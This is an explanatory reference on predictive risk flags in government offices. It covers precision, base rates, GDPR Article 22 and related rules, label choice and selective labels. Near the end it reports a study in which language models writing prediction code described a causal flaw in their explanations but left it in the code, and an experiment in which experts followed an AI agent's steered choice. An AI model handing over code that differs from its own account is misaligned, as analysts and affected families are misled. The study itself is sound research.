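# How governments in OECD countries validate predictive models, set thresholds and review automated flags

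## How an automated flag works in a government office

Tax offices, benefit agencies, employment services and child protection teams receive more cases than their staff can examine closely. Many use a predictive model to choose which cases a person should look at. The model is a computer program that has learned from past cases which facts tend to go together with a particular outcome, such as an overpaid benefit. It gives each new case a score meant to show how likely that outcome is. If the score reaches a threshold the office has set in advance, the system marks, or flags, the case for human attention. A flag is not a finding against the person, although some offices have treated it as one.

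Automated flagging systems are common in the 38 mostly wealthy democracies in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Most offices that run them assure the public that a person makes the final decision. How much protection this gives depends first on how often the flags are right. They are right less often than most people would guess.

### From claim to appeal

A request for an advance on Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people of working age, shows how an automated flag works from start to finish. New claimants who cannot manage until their first payment can ask for up to the full amount early and repay it later. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to screen these requests for fraud. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record, describes the process.

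When someone requests an advance, the benefit system sends the claim data to the model, which returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. The model learned from the recorded outcomes of earlier requests, called labels, and mistakes in the labels carry over into the scores. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, DWP staff review requests that score above the threshold. The reviewer, the official who examines a flagged case before it has consequences, looks at the available information and approves or declines the advance. Approving a flagged request is an override, a decision that departs from what the model indicated.

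DWP does not show its reviewers the score or tell them that a model flagged the case. It also sends them a control sample of cases chosen at random, regardless of score. DWP says it does this to limit human bias. An official who knows that a computer rated a case as high risk may follow the rating despite signs that it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. The law separately determines whether a review counts as meaningful human involvement, which requires more than a formality.

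A claimant who gets a refusal can appeal through the ordinary channel or make another request. The refusal does not automatically end the underlying Universal Credit claim. For honest claimants, the usual effect of a flag is delay. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment of the same tool, puts the median delay at one day, comparing flagged requests that staff approved with requests that went through automatically. The median gives little information about the slowest cases, and even a day's delay can matter to somebody with no money.

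A request that scores below the threshold, and that no other fraud control picks up, can go to payment without anyone looking at it. Public argument about these systems is nearly all about flagged requests, because those are the ones that leave people waiting for money, answering questions and lodging appeals. Nobody appeals against a payment they had no right to, so an office hears about many of its wrong flags but hardly any of its misses unless it looks for them. A control sample is the most direct way to do that. A miss costs money in a benefits system and can leave a child unvisited in child protection.

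### Rules, scores and language models

People use the word "algorithm" for several kinds of system that fail in different ways and need different tests.

With a fixed rule, a person writes down beforehand what counts as suspicious. DWP's data-matching systems work roughly this way, picking out discrepancies between the ministry's records on a claimant and those of other agencies. Anyone with access to the rule can read and challenge it, but fixed rules can still cause harm. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI across functions* reports that Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts by averaging people's income, issued 470,000 incorrect debt notices without human verification. The OECD adds that many people would not call Robodebt artificial intelligence.

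For a statistical or machine-learning score, a program uses labelled past cases to work out how much weight to give each fact, instead of a person writing the rule. The result may be a short formula or something no official can follow line by line. The advances model is of this type. Because it produces a number rather than a yes or no, the office can make it stricter or more lenient by moving the threshold, without changing the model.

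Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, have begun to appear in casework too. The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, tested one that summarises asylum interview transcripts and reported the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Specialists checked every summary before it was used in the pilot and rejected 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Of the users who worked with the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. The minister Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, told Parliament that staff cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must still read all the evidence.

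When a language model summarizes a case for an official, the summary has no threshold and raises no flag. Its typical error is a missing or false statement, which can affect how the official sees the case. Counting right and wrong flags will not detect such errors. But if an office uses a language model to sort cases into urgent and routine, the model is producing flags, and the office can test them like any others.

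### Counting right and wrong flags

In this invented example, an office receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are wrong. Its model flags 60% of the wrong claims and 8% of the correct ones. Every claim therefore falls into one of four groups: wrong and flagged, wrong and not flagged, correct and flagged, or correct and not flagged.

| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
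| Flagged | 1,200 | 7,840 | 9,040 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 90,160 | 90,960 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The usual measures all come from dividing one number in this table by another. What separates them is the number underneath.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all claims that are wrong | 2,000 / 100,000 | 2% |
| Sensitivity | Share of wrong claims that the model flags | 1,200 / 2,000 | 60% |
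| False positive rate | Share of correct claims that the model flags all the same | 7,840 / 98,000 | 8% |
| Precision | Share of flagged claims that are in fact wrong | 1,200 / 9,040 | about 13% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged claims as a share of all claims in a group | 7,840 / 100,000 | 7.8% |

DWP calls precision the true discovery rate. The false positive share is close to the false positive rate here only because nearly all the claims are correct. The two differ more in a group with many wrong claims, which matters when an office compares groups.

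Overall accuracy, the share of claims that the model classifies correctly, is not on the list because it can be misleading when few claims are wrong. This model classifies 91,360 claims correctly, or 91.4%, while a model that never flagged anything would get 98,000 right, or 98%, without finding any of the wrong claims.

Checking calibration requires the scores themselves, not just the four cells. A model is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 20% of the claims scored 0.2 turn out to be wrong. If the invented model is calibrated, the average score among its flagged claims must equal its precision, about 0.13. A claim labelled "high risk" would then have, on average, about a one in eight chance of being wrong.

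The bottom row of cells is the hard one to fill in. To estimate its 800 misses, the office could review a random sample of 1,000 unflagged claims, and should expect to find about nine wrong ones. By chance it could instead find four or fifteen, and would then estimate the total number of misses at about 360 or about 1,360. Checking for misses takes many reviews that mostly find nothing, which may be why offices under pressure are tempted to skip it.

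The table's columns also depend on human judgement, because in practice a claim is "wrong" when somebody has decided it is wrong. DWP counts a referral from its advances model as correct when the employee declined the payment, so its precision measures agreement between the model and the staff. If staff decline a sound request that the model referred, the table still counts the referral as correct.

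Published figures often give only one of the counts needed to assess a model's accuracy. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP reported that over three years its staff had rejected around 7,000 advance requests that the model identified as high risk. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, calculated that this was about 2,300 a year, equivalent to less than 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances paid in 2024/25. This proportion shows how small a part of the caseload the confirmed flags make up, but it does not measure the model's precision or sensitivity. Calculating precision would require the number of requests that the model flagged, and DWP omits the scale of the tool's use from its public record on the ground that disclosure could help fraudsters. Calculating sensitivity would require the number of frauds that went undetected.

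### Why most flags are wrong when few claims are

In the hypothetical office, 87% of the flagged claims are correct, but the model is still useful. Staff find 1,200 wrong claims among the 9,040 it flags. They would find about 181 if they reviewed the same number at random, so the model helps them find between six and seven times as many.

Most of the flags are wrong because there are 49 correct claims for each wrong one. The system flags 8% of the correct claims, which is 7,840, and 60% of the wrong claims, which is 1,200. Raising sensitivity to 100% at the same false positive rate would increase precision to only about 20%. To make half the flags right while still catching 60% of the wrong claims, the office would have to cut the false positive rate from 8% to about 1.2%.

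The same reasoning fits in one line if one works with odds, the number of wrong claims for each correct one:

odds that a flagged claim is wrong = odds that any claim is wrong × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

The last term, 60 / 8 or 7.5, describes the model at its current threshold. The term before it, 2,000 / 98,000 or about 0.02, describes the population. Multiplying them gives odds of about 0.15, which is equivalent to the precision of 13%. Changing only the base rate produces very different results per 100,000 claims.

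| Base rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 300 | 7,960 | 3.6% |
| 2% | 1,200 | 7,840 | 13% |
| 10% | 6,000 | 7,200 | 45% |
| 20% | 12,000 | 6,400 | 65% |

Most of this model's flags are correct only where the base rate is above roughly 12%. An office that tests a model on a suspicious batch of claims and then applies it to all claimants should expect precision to fall, even if the model has not changed.

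The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a tool that scores housing benefit claims for possible fraud and error. In the pilot, two-thirds of the claims rated high-risk were being paid the wrong amount, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The Guardian reported from official figures that, over three years of live use, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, more than 200,000 people were wrongly investigated, and about £4.4 million was spent on checks that saved no money.

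Both outlets attribute this to an underperforming algorithm, and they may be right. Under the odds formula, however, precision would also fall from two-thirds to one-third, with sensitivity and false positive rate unchanged, if the odds of error in the population dropped to a quarter of what they were, for example if errors fell from one claim in three to one in nine. A lower threshold could also have contributed. Telling these causes apart requires knowing the base rate in both the pilot and live use, which is another reason to keep a control sample running. The cause makes no difference to people who are wrongly flagged, but it does affect the remedy, since retraining a model will not change a low base rate. An office can instead raise the threshold and accept more misses, or make the review quick and painless enough that a wrong flag does little damage.

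### Where governments use such tools, and how little they measure

The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the best overview across countries, examines 200 government uses of AI in 11 areas of work. A quarter of them were for detecting improper transactions or assessing integrity risks. Portugal's Court of Audit, for example, is introducing risk assessment to decide which public contracts to audit first. Governments also use scores to direct help. Sweden's employment service predicts job seekers' chances of finding work and uses the result to guide the support they get. The OECD gathered its cases from desk research and officials' accounts, and warns that its percentages do not generalise to all government AI.

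Most of the systems are technically simple. Tax administration and procurement rely heavily on fixed rules, while law enforcement and anti-corruption bodies use more machine learning. Language models were still uncommon in the 200 cases. Most of the 200 had moved beyond small pilots, but few had spread beyond the office or process where they began. The OECD acknowledges in a companion chapter, *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*, that it tended to select more advanced cases. In the European Commission's larger collection of nearly 1,500 cases, 58% were still in planning, pilot or development.

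There is little evidence on results. The OECD found that most governments lack the processes to measure what their systems achieve or what harm they do, and it cites a UK government finding that only 8% of AI projects there showed measurable benefits. The figures that exist tend to cover only the top left cell of the table. For example, Austria's finance ministry ran 6.5 million tax and customs cases through its analytics centre in 2023 and credits the work with about €185 million in extra revenue. That figure doesn't show how many people had to answer questions about a correct return.

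A newer survey, the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), covers 36 member countries; Germany and the United States did not take part. The central government used AI in 35 of the 36. Only 10 countries reported any study of the financial or other impact of an AI use case, and 11 audited systems after putting them into service. Yet half said they base decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential efficiency or savings, and the OECD questions what evidence they are using.

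The OECD advises governments but cannot fine an agency or order it to switch off a model. Its AI Principles, which 48 countries and the European Union have signed up to, call for transparency, accountability and respect for human rights. Its reports encourage governments to start with uses expected to bring high benefit at low risk. An office's legal duties when it acts on a flag come from national law and, in much of Europe, also from EU law.

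## What the law requires of human review

In the EU, the central rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a ban, so an office can breach it even if nobody has invoked the right. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. A tax office or benefit agency can usually rely only on the third.

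Article 22's ban can apply even when an office's staff make the final decision on flagged cases. It applies only if the flag is itself a decision, the flag significantly affects the person concerned, and no human is meaningfully involved before that effect occurs. Other duties, such as the duty not to discriminate, apply whether or not the ban does.

### Is the flag itself a decision?

The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The bureau uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict how likely a person is to repay a loan, and it supplies the score to banks. A bank employee then decides on the loan, but according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA was itself making an automated decision when it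 calculated the score.

*Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025) traces the Court's reasoning through three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability because it was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant could ask the bank to explain the logic of the score, which the bank did not know, while SCHUFA, which did know, would not have to explain it.

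A ministry's data unit that passes scores to caseworkers could be in SCHUFA's position if the caseworkers nearly always follow them. Çapkurt, a lecturer in administrative law at Leiden University, concludes that this depends entirely on how the score affects the recipient's conduct. An office therefore needs to know how often its reviewers depart from the model's output. In the SCHUFA case, the banks' habits were on the record. If an office keeps no such record or does not disclose it, neither the person affected nor a judge can easily tell whether the office is breaking the law.

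The ruling alarmed the Dutch government, whose Tax Administration runs every income tax return through automated selection rules. Returns that trigger no rule get an automatic assessment, and staff may check the others by hand. The finance ministry asked the state's lawyer, the firm Pels Rijcken, whether this was lawful.

Pels Rijcken's *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024) examines ten sample rules and classes eight as profiling, the GDPR's term for automatically evaluating someone's personal aspects, typically to predict reliability or behaviour. One of the eight selects people who deduct mortgage interest for the first time, because they often make mistakes. Another uses earlier corrections, fines, payment behaviour and the number of people registered at an address. The other two rules only establish facts. One compares a deduction with the legal maximum for the taxpayer's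 age, and the other compares a claimed disability credit with the benefit agency's records.

The ministry then put the question to the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Its October 2024 reply, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*, agrees with the lawyer on this point. Any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual is a decision under Article 22, even if it would not be one under Dutch administrative law. Selecting a return for a manual check is therefore a decision based on profiling. Whether a selection rule counts as profiling depends on its purpose. Selecting everyone above a certain amount is profiling if the office assumes that errors are more common there, but not if a different statutory rate starts at that amount. An office that flags 1% also profiles the other 99%, because the same processing gives them a low-risk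 profile.

For a predictive model of the kind this reference covers, then, the answer is nearly always yes.

### Does the flag significantly affect the person?

The lawyer and the authority disagree about whether being selected for a check is in itself a significant effect. Dutch law lifts the ban for routine automated decisions by public bodies, such as awarding child benefit, but not for decisions based on profiling. Those need a specific law, and Çapkurt points out that no sector had one. If selection is a significant effect, every Dutch public body that selects people this way is acting unlawfully.

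Pels Rijcken thought it very likely that selection does affect people significantly. The firm looked beyond the flag to everything the selection system might lead to:

- A taxpayer whom an official asks for more information has a legal duty to cooperate, which costs time.
- The assessment may arrive later.
- A manual check is more likely to turn up other irregularities, which can cost the taxpayer money.
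- A check this year may lead to checks in later years.

Some rules single out groups known to make more mistakes, such as new entrepreneurs. According to European guidelines, processing that has little effect on most people can still seriously affect vulnerable people.

Pels Rijcken found support in earlier cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam appeal court held that a taxi platform's "fraud probability score" significantly affected drivers, even those it cleared, because further measures depended on it. In 2020 a court in The Hague found that risk reports from SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data to detect fraud, had a significant effect on private life even though they did not always have to lead to further investigation. Participating agencies could use a report for up to 20 months and could pass it to police and prosecutors on request. The firm concedes that it is unclear whether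 the Hague court was applying Article 22 or the right to privacy.

Pels Rijcken also considered two objections to its view. The first is that choosing to check a return does not change what the taxpayer owes. The firm accepted this as technically correct but replied that a checked return is in practice more likely to be corrected. The second is that the office may check anybody, so nobody can complain of being chosen. The firm answered that using a legal power selectively can itself be a significant effect. It added that no court had ruled on a case like this one.

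The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, by contrast, considers that the time and effort of an ordinary, foreseeable check do not normally affect anyone significantly. It takes the same view of a later assessment, or even a full audit of a small business's books. Nor does it count a higher chance that an unfavourable error comes to light as a significant effect, because the law prescribes a correct assessment for everyone in the same situation.

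The authority described flags that cross the legal threshold. These include a flag that triggers an unannounced home visit with no human decision, a risk label that the office automatically shares with other agencies, a label that works against someone for years, and a flag that leads to further flags and full checks in later years. A substantially higher chance of serious consequences can also be enough. The test is what this kind of decision could do to people, so an office cannot defend it by citing a case that ended well.

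The two opinions differ mainly in how they treat the manual check. The lawyer sees it as something the computer does to the taxpayer, while the authority sees it as a safeguard that protects the taxpayer from the computer. The authority's reading is easier to apply because it does not outlaw all risk-based checking, and its argument about correct assessments is persuasive up to a point. It fits less well where few cases contain errors, because most people flagged there have nothing to correct and only bear the burden of the check. That burden is heavier for someone waiting for a first benefit payment than for someone answering a letter about a tax deduction.

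The lawyer and the authority also disagreed about returns that nobody checks. Pels Rijcken thought Article 22 probably covered the selection of these returns as well, because the automatic assessment that follows has legal effect. The authority reasoned that profiling determines whether anyone checks a return, but the amount due follows from the taxpayer's own figures and other facts already on file. It concluded that the assessment is not based on profiling and that the Dutch exemption covers it.

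### Is a human meaningfully involved before the effect?

A person must review an automated decision before it takes effect and have the power to stop it. The original decision still counts as automated even if it can be appealed afterwards.

European guidelines, as Pels Rijcken summarises them, require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Someone who routinely adopts the system's recommendation is not meaningfully involved. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, adds that the official must understand how the selection works and how it shapes the final decision. In a tax case, the official must at least check whether the assumption behind the flag holds for this taxpayer. If a rule flags first-time buyers because they often make mistakes, the official has to find out whether this buyer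 made one. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expanded on this in practical guidance in July 2025.

Meaningful involvement is one of five conditions under which, according to the authority, a public body may select cases by risk without a specific law:

- The body has examined the risk of discrimination and dealt with it.
- It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs all the same.
- The selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human involvement.
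- The selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
- The person can find out about the selection, at the latest when the final decision arrives.

Under the advice, the office also may not select people using criteria that nobody can properly examine, such as the weights in a neural network, because a person who suspects discrimination would have no way to prove it in court. This limit could rule out some machine-learning models.

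Çapkurt finds much of this hard to reconcile with Article 22. The GDPR does require discrimination checks and openness, but they do not determine whether a decision is solely automated. She also objects to the weight the authority puts on what the official knows, because Article 22 sets no standard of knowledge. Its purpose is to prevent an office from acting on the score alone, so the test should be how far the score determines what the official does. On her reading, a decision to investigate that depends only on a profile would probably fall under the ban, however ordinary the investigation. She thinks a welfare pilot in Amsterdam probably fell outside it, because staff worked through a checklist and could decide whether a flagged application needed investigation.

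Testing what a reviewer knows can give a different result from testing how much the model influences the decision. A Dutch office that hid the flag from its reviewers, as the UK benefits department does with Universal Credit advances, would struggle to meet the authority's test, because an official who does not know why a case was selected cannot check the assumption behind the selection. The office would have a better chance under Çapkurt's test, because a score that the reviewer never sees has little influence on the decision. Knowing how a model works seems useful for challenging it, but an official who understood the model perfectly and approved everything it suggested would still pass a legal test that required only that knowledge.

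More broadly, Çapkurt objects that the authority overlooked the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. An office that analyses private data to profile people needs a legal basis, and the deeper the intrusion, the more precise that basis must be. Without a sufficiently precise basis, an office can lose in court even if it meets all five of the authority's conditions. The court in The Hague set aside the SyRI legislation on this ground. In 2017 the Dutch Supreme Court found that tax inspectors had no sufficiently precise basis for using police number-plate photographs to choose whom to investigate.

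### What the Dutch Tax Administration could show

In December 2024 the Dutch cabinet adopted the authority's conclusion, with the reservation that each process needed its own assessment, so it did not have to legislate for every selection system at once. But in parliamentary answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house, the government acknowledged that the norms for automated risk selection were not yet settled.

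The authority had written its advice without investigating what the Tax Administration was doing, and asked the administration about this in March 2025. The answers led to a letter in August, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), in which the authority expressed serious concern and called for a plan to test every selection tool against the law. According to the annex, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the administration had more than 100 selection tools in use, the oldest from the mid-1990s, and only a few had involved machine learning.

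| What the authority asked about | Share of the 100-plus tools |
|---|---|
| Human involvement, according to the administration | More than 75% |
| No human involvement | Nearly 15% |
| Selection criteria based on general experience | 40% |
| Origin of the criteria not recorded | Nearly 15% |
| Criteria based on statistical analysis | Less than 10% |
| Data protection impact assessment carried out | Less than 10% |

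The first row shows only that a person was involved at some point. The authority told the administration to find out whether that involvement was meaningful. It added that a tool with no human involvement is not necessarily unlawful, since some selections have no significant effect. It was stricter about the criteria. "Experience" is not an objective justification for treating people differently, and an office cannot demonstrate a justification that it never wrote down.

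The plan was due on 1 December 2025. Almost a year later, the authority published its assessment of data protection at the Tax Administration. The report covers 2024 to mid-2026, according to the letter to parliament in 1848.nl's *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026). According to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026), the administration fell short on ten of the twelve points examined. It could not show that humans were meaningfully involved in decisions that use algorithms, and it was doing too little to prevent discriminatory selection. A spokesperson said getting data protection in order everywhere would take several more years.

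The finding concerns proof, because the GDPR requires the office to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Officials may well have reviewed many flagged returns with care, but to show compliance the office would need records of what reviewers looked at, what they could change and how often they changed it.

*Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the authority has removed one obstacle to the discrimination checks by allowing the administration to use sensitive personal data for them in exceptional cases.

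### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. An office must ask much the same questions as before, but the answers now have different legal consequences.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, an office must consider, among other things, how far it used profiling to reach the decision. A decision is "significant" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

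Article 22B keeps the old restriction mainly for significant decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. An office needs either explicit consent for these decisions, or a contract or law combined with a substantial public interest. Disability benefit claims contain health data, so the stricter rule still applies to a large part of the welfare system.

An office may take other significant decisions without human involvement if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. These require it to inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

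A British office that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement therefore takes on the duties in Article 22C, but it has not necessarily broken the law, whereas a Dutch office making the same decision from a profile might have. Much of the British protection comes later and depends on the person noticing that something is wrong and asking for help.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, published its interpretation of the articles in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft released for consultation on 31 March 2026. It said it would withdraw the previous version once the new one was final. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The articles already bind offices, but anyone relying on the draft's wording should check whether the regulator has since changed it.

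### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the system itself as well as the decisions people take with it. Article 14 requires the provider, the organisation that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system works, and to keep its logs for at least six months. An agency that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

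These duties apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk. The most relevant are systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The list also includes certain uses in policing, migration and asylum. It does not mention systems that employment services use to sort job seekers, or systems that sort child protection reports, so whether the duties apply to these seems to depend on whether the score helps determine access to an essential service.

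Ordinary tax selection is not on the list, and a recital states that systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities do not count as law enforcement. Systems that only carry out rules written by people fall outside the Act's definition of AI. For most of the Dutch Tax Administration's tools, Article 22 of the GDPR therefore remains the more important provision.

A benefit agency with a predictive model can seldom use the Act's exemption for some systems that only prepare for a human assessment. A system that flags cases for review may seem to fit this exemption, but a system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk.

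The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. The postponement does not affect Article 22, which already applies to the same systems.

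### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an internal government policy that binds federal departments. It covers systems that assist or replace human judgement, including simple rule-based ones, so it still applies when an official signs off on each case.

Before using a system, the department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. These range from level I, for decisions with little impact that are easy to reverse, to level IV, for those with very high and irreversible impact. Requirements such as outside review, explanation and staff training increase with the level. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The head of the department must approve a level III system, and the Treasury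 Board, the cabinet committee that issued the directive, must approve a level IV system. The board revised the directive in June 2025.

In the United States, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21 in April 2025, setting minimum practices for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and they must stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements unless a senior official grants a waiver.

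The memo still covers a system with a human reviewer if the reviewer relies mainly on the system's output, which is close to the reasoning in SCHUFA. But the memo does not bind the states and counties that run child protection and much of the welfare system.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires of humans | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful involvement before the effect, unless an exception applies | Applies since May 2018 |
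| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | The same kind of decisions | Human intervention on request; stricter limits for sensitive data | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Listed high-risk uses, including public benefits | Trained overseers with authority to override the system | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal systems that make or support administrative decisions | A human makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Revised June 2025 |
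| US: memo M-25-21 | Federal AI that is a principal basis for high-impact decisions | Suitable oversight, trained operators and a route of appeal | Issued April 2025; one year to comply |

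## Choosing what the model predicts and testing it before use

A model predicts whatever its labels record. If the label is "an official stopped the payment", the score estimates how likely an official is to stop the payment, which can differ from how likely the claim is to be wrong. A model can predict the wrong thing very accurately, so the office has to decide what the model should predict before it measures accuracy.

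### A real event or a past decision

Japan began building a national tool to help child consultation centres, the local offices that handle abuse reports, decide whether to take a child into temporary custody. The health ministry (2022), in *児童虐待におけるAIの活用等について*, a set of slides on using AI in child abuse cases, described two planned scores. One would show how often officials had taken similar children into custody. The other would estimate how likely somebody was to report the child again.

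The custody score predicts a decision, so it can show new employees what their colleagues would usually have done. This is useful in an office with many inexperienced staff, but the score cannot show whether those colleagues were right. If they regularly overlooked one kind of abuse, the score will miss it too.

The ministry's slides also give results for a separate research model, tested on 1,731 past cases from Mie prefecture. The model's recommendation matched the official decision in 91% of them. But officials had taken only 249 of the children into custody, so a model that never recommended custody would have matched about 86%. Precision is more informative. Officials had taken 165 (68%) of the 242 children for whom the model recommended custody, compared with 14% of all the children, so the model had clearly learned something about how officials decide. These figures don't measure whether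 children who stayed at home came to harm.

The UK's model for Universal Credit advances, which the benefits department also judges against staff decisions, has the same limitation.

Offices often train a model to predict a decision because the event itself is hard to observe. They may also use a substitute that is easy to count. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, describe a widely used American healthcare model that predicted spending to find the patients with the greatest medical need. It predicted spending well for both Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

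After choosing the right event, an office still has to decide whether to predict if it will happen or how large it will be. A tax model that predicts whether a return contains an error treats a $100 mistake like a $20,000 one. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), a study of US tax audits, found that switching to predicting the amount moves audits towards people with higher incomes.

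An office can check what its score means by completing the sentence "a score of 0.3 means that 30 in 100 such cases will..." using only what the label records. If the label records only that staff declined a case, the sentence ends "be declined by our staff", and the office shouldn't call the score a fraud risk.

### When the office's own action changes the outcome

A label that records a real event can still mislead if the office intervened in some of the cases. Suppose 100 children have files that describe a serious injury, and 60 of them would come to harm again if nobody stepped in. Staff step in for 80 children, which cuts the risk for those children to 10%. Eight of the 80 come to harm, as do 12 of the other 20, so the records show 20 harmed children rather than 60.

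Another 100 children have milder files and a 25% risk. Staff do nothing, and the records show 25 harmed children. A model trained on these records would rank the milder files as more dangerous, because the office had protected most of the children in the serious ones.

An office that screens reports needs to know the risk if it does nothing. It can estimate this from the cases it left alone:

risk without intervention = share harmed among similar cases in which nobody intervened

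In the example, this gives 12 / 20, the correct 60%. The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that, among children with similar files, staff did not choose whom to help based on signs missing from the files. If the 20 children they did not help were the ones who seemed safest on a home visit, the estimate will be too low. The second is that staff left some children with similar files without help, since otherwise the records would not show what happens to such children without it.

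Analysts increasingly ask language models to write prediction code. Zhang and Coston tested whether that code uses a suitable method for estimating the outcome without intervention. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for child protection, healthcare and job training, varied how much guidance the request contained, and checked the code in all 9,240 responses.

| Models and guidance | Child protection | Healthcare | Job training |
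|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Older models, told how decisions affect outcomes | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Newer models, told how decisions affect outcomes | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The newer models became available in September 2026. Zhang and Coston suspect that results were best on the job training dataset because researchers have used it to study cause and effect for decades, so it may have been in the models' training data.

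The newer models avoided this mistake when given a plain description of the setting, so it is easy to prevent if the person writing the request knows about it. Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' child protection responses described the problem in the explanation but left it in the code. Most of those responses included a warning that a careful reader would catch, but analysts may not read carefully. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

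### The missing outcomes of cases nobody checked

An office usually finds out whether a claim was wrong only if someone investigated it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose an office receives 5,000 claims from self-employed people and 5,000 from employees, and 10% of the claims in each group are wrong. Investigators check 1,000 of the self-employed claims at random. They check 100 of the employees' claims, all after tip-offs, and do not record the tip-offs in the data.

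| | Self-employed | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Claims that are in fact wrong | 500 (10%) | 500 (10%) |
| Claims checked | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong claims found | 100 | 40 |
| Error rate if unchecked claims count as correct | 2% | 0.8% |
| Error rate among checked claims only | 10% | 40% |

The self-employed and employees have the same true risk, but if an analyst counts unchecked claims as correct, the model will rate the self-employed as two and a half times as risky as employees. Leaving the unchecked claims out will make it rate employees as four times as risky as the self-employed.

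Testing either model on more of the same records would not reveal the mistake, because the test data have the same gaps. Once the model is in use, the mistake can reinforce itself, because the office checks more of the claims that score highly, finds that some are wrong, and adds those to the data for the next version.

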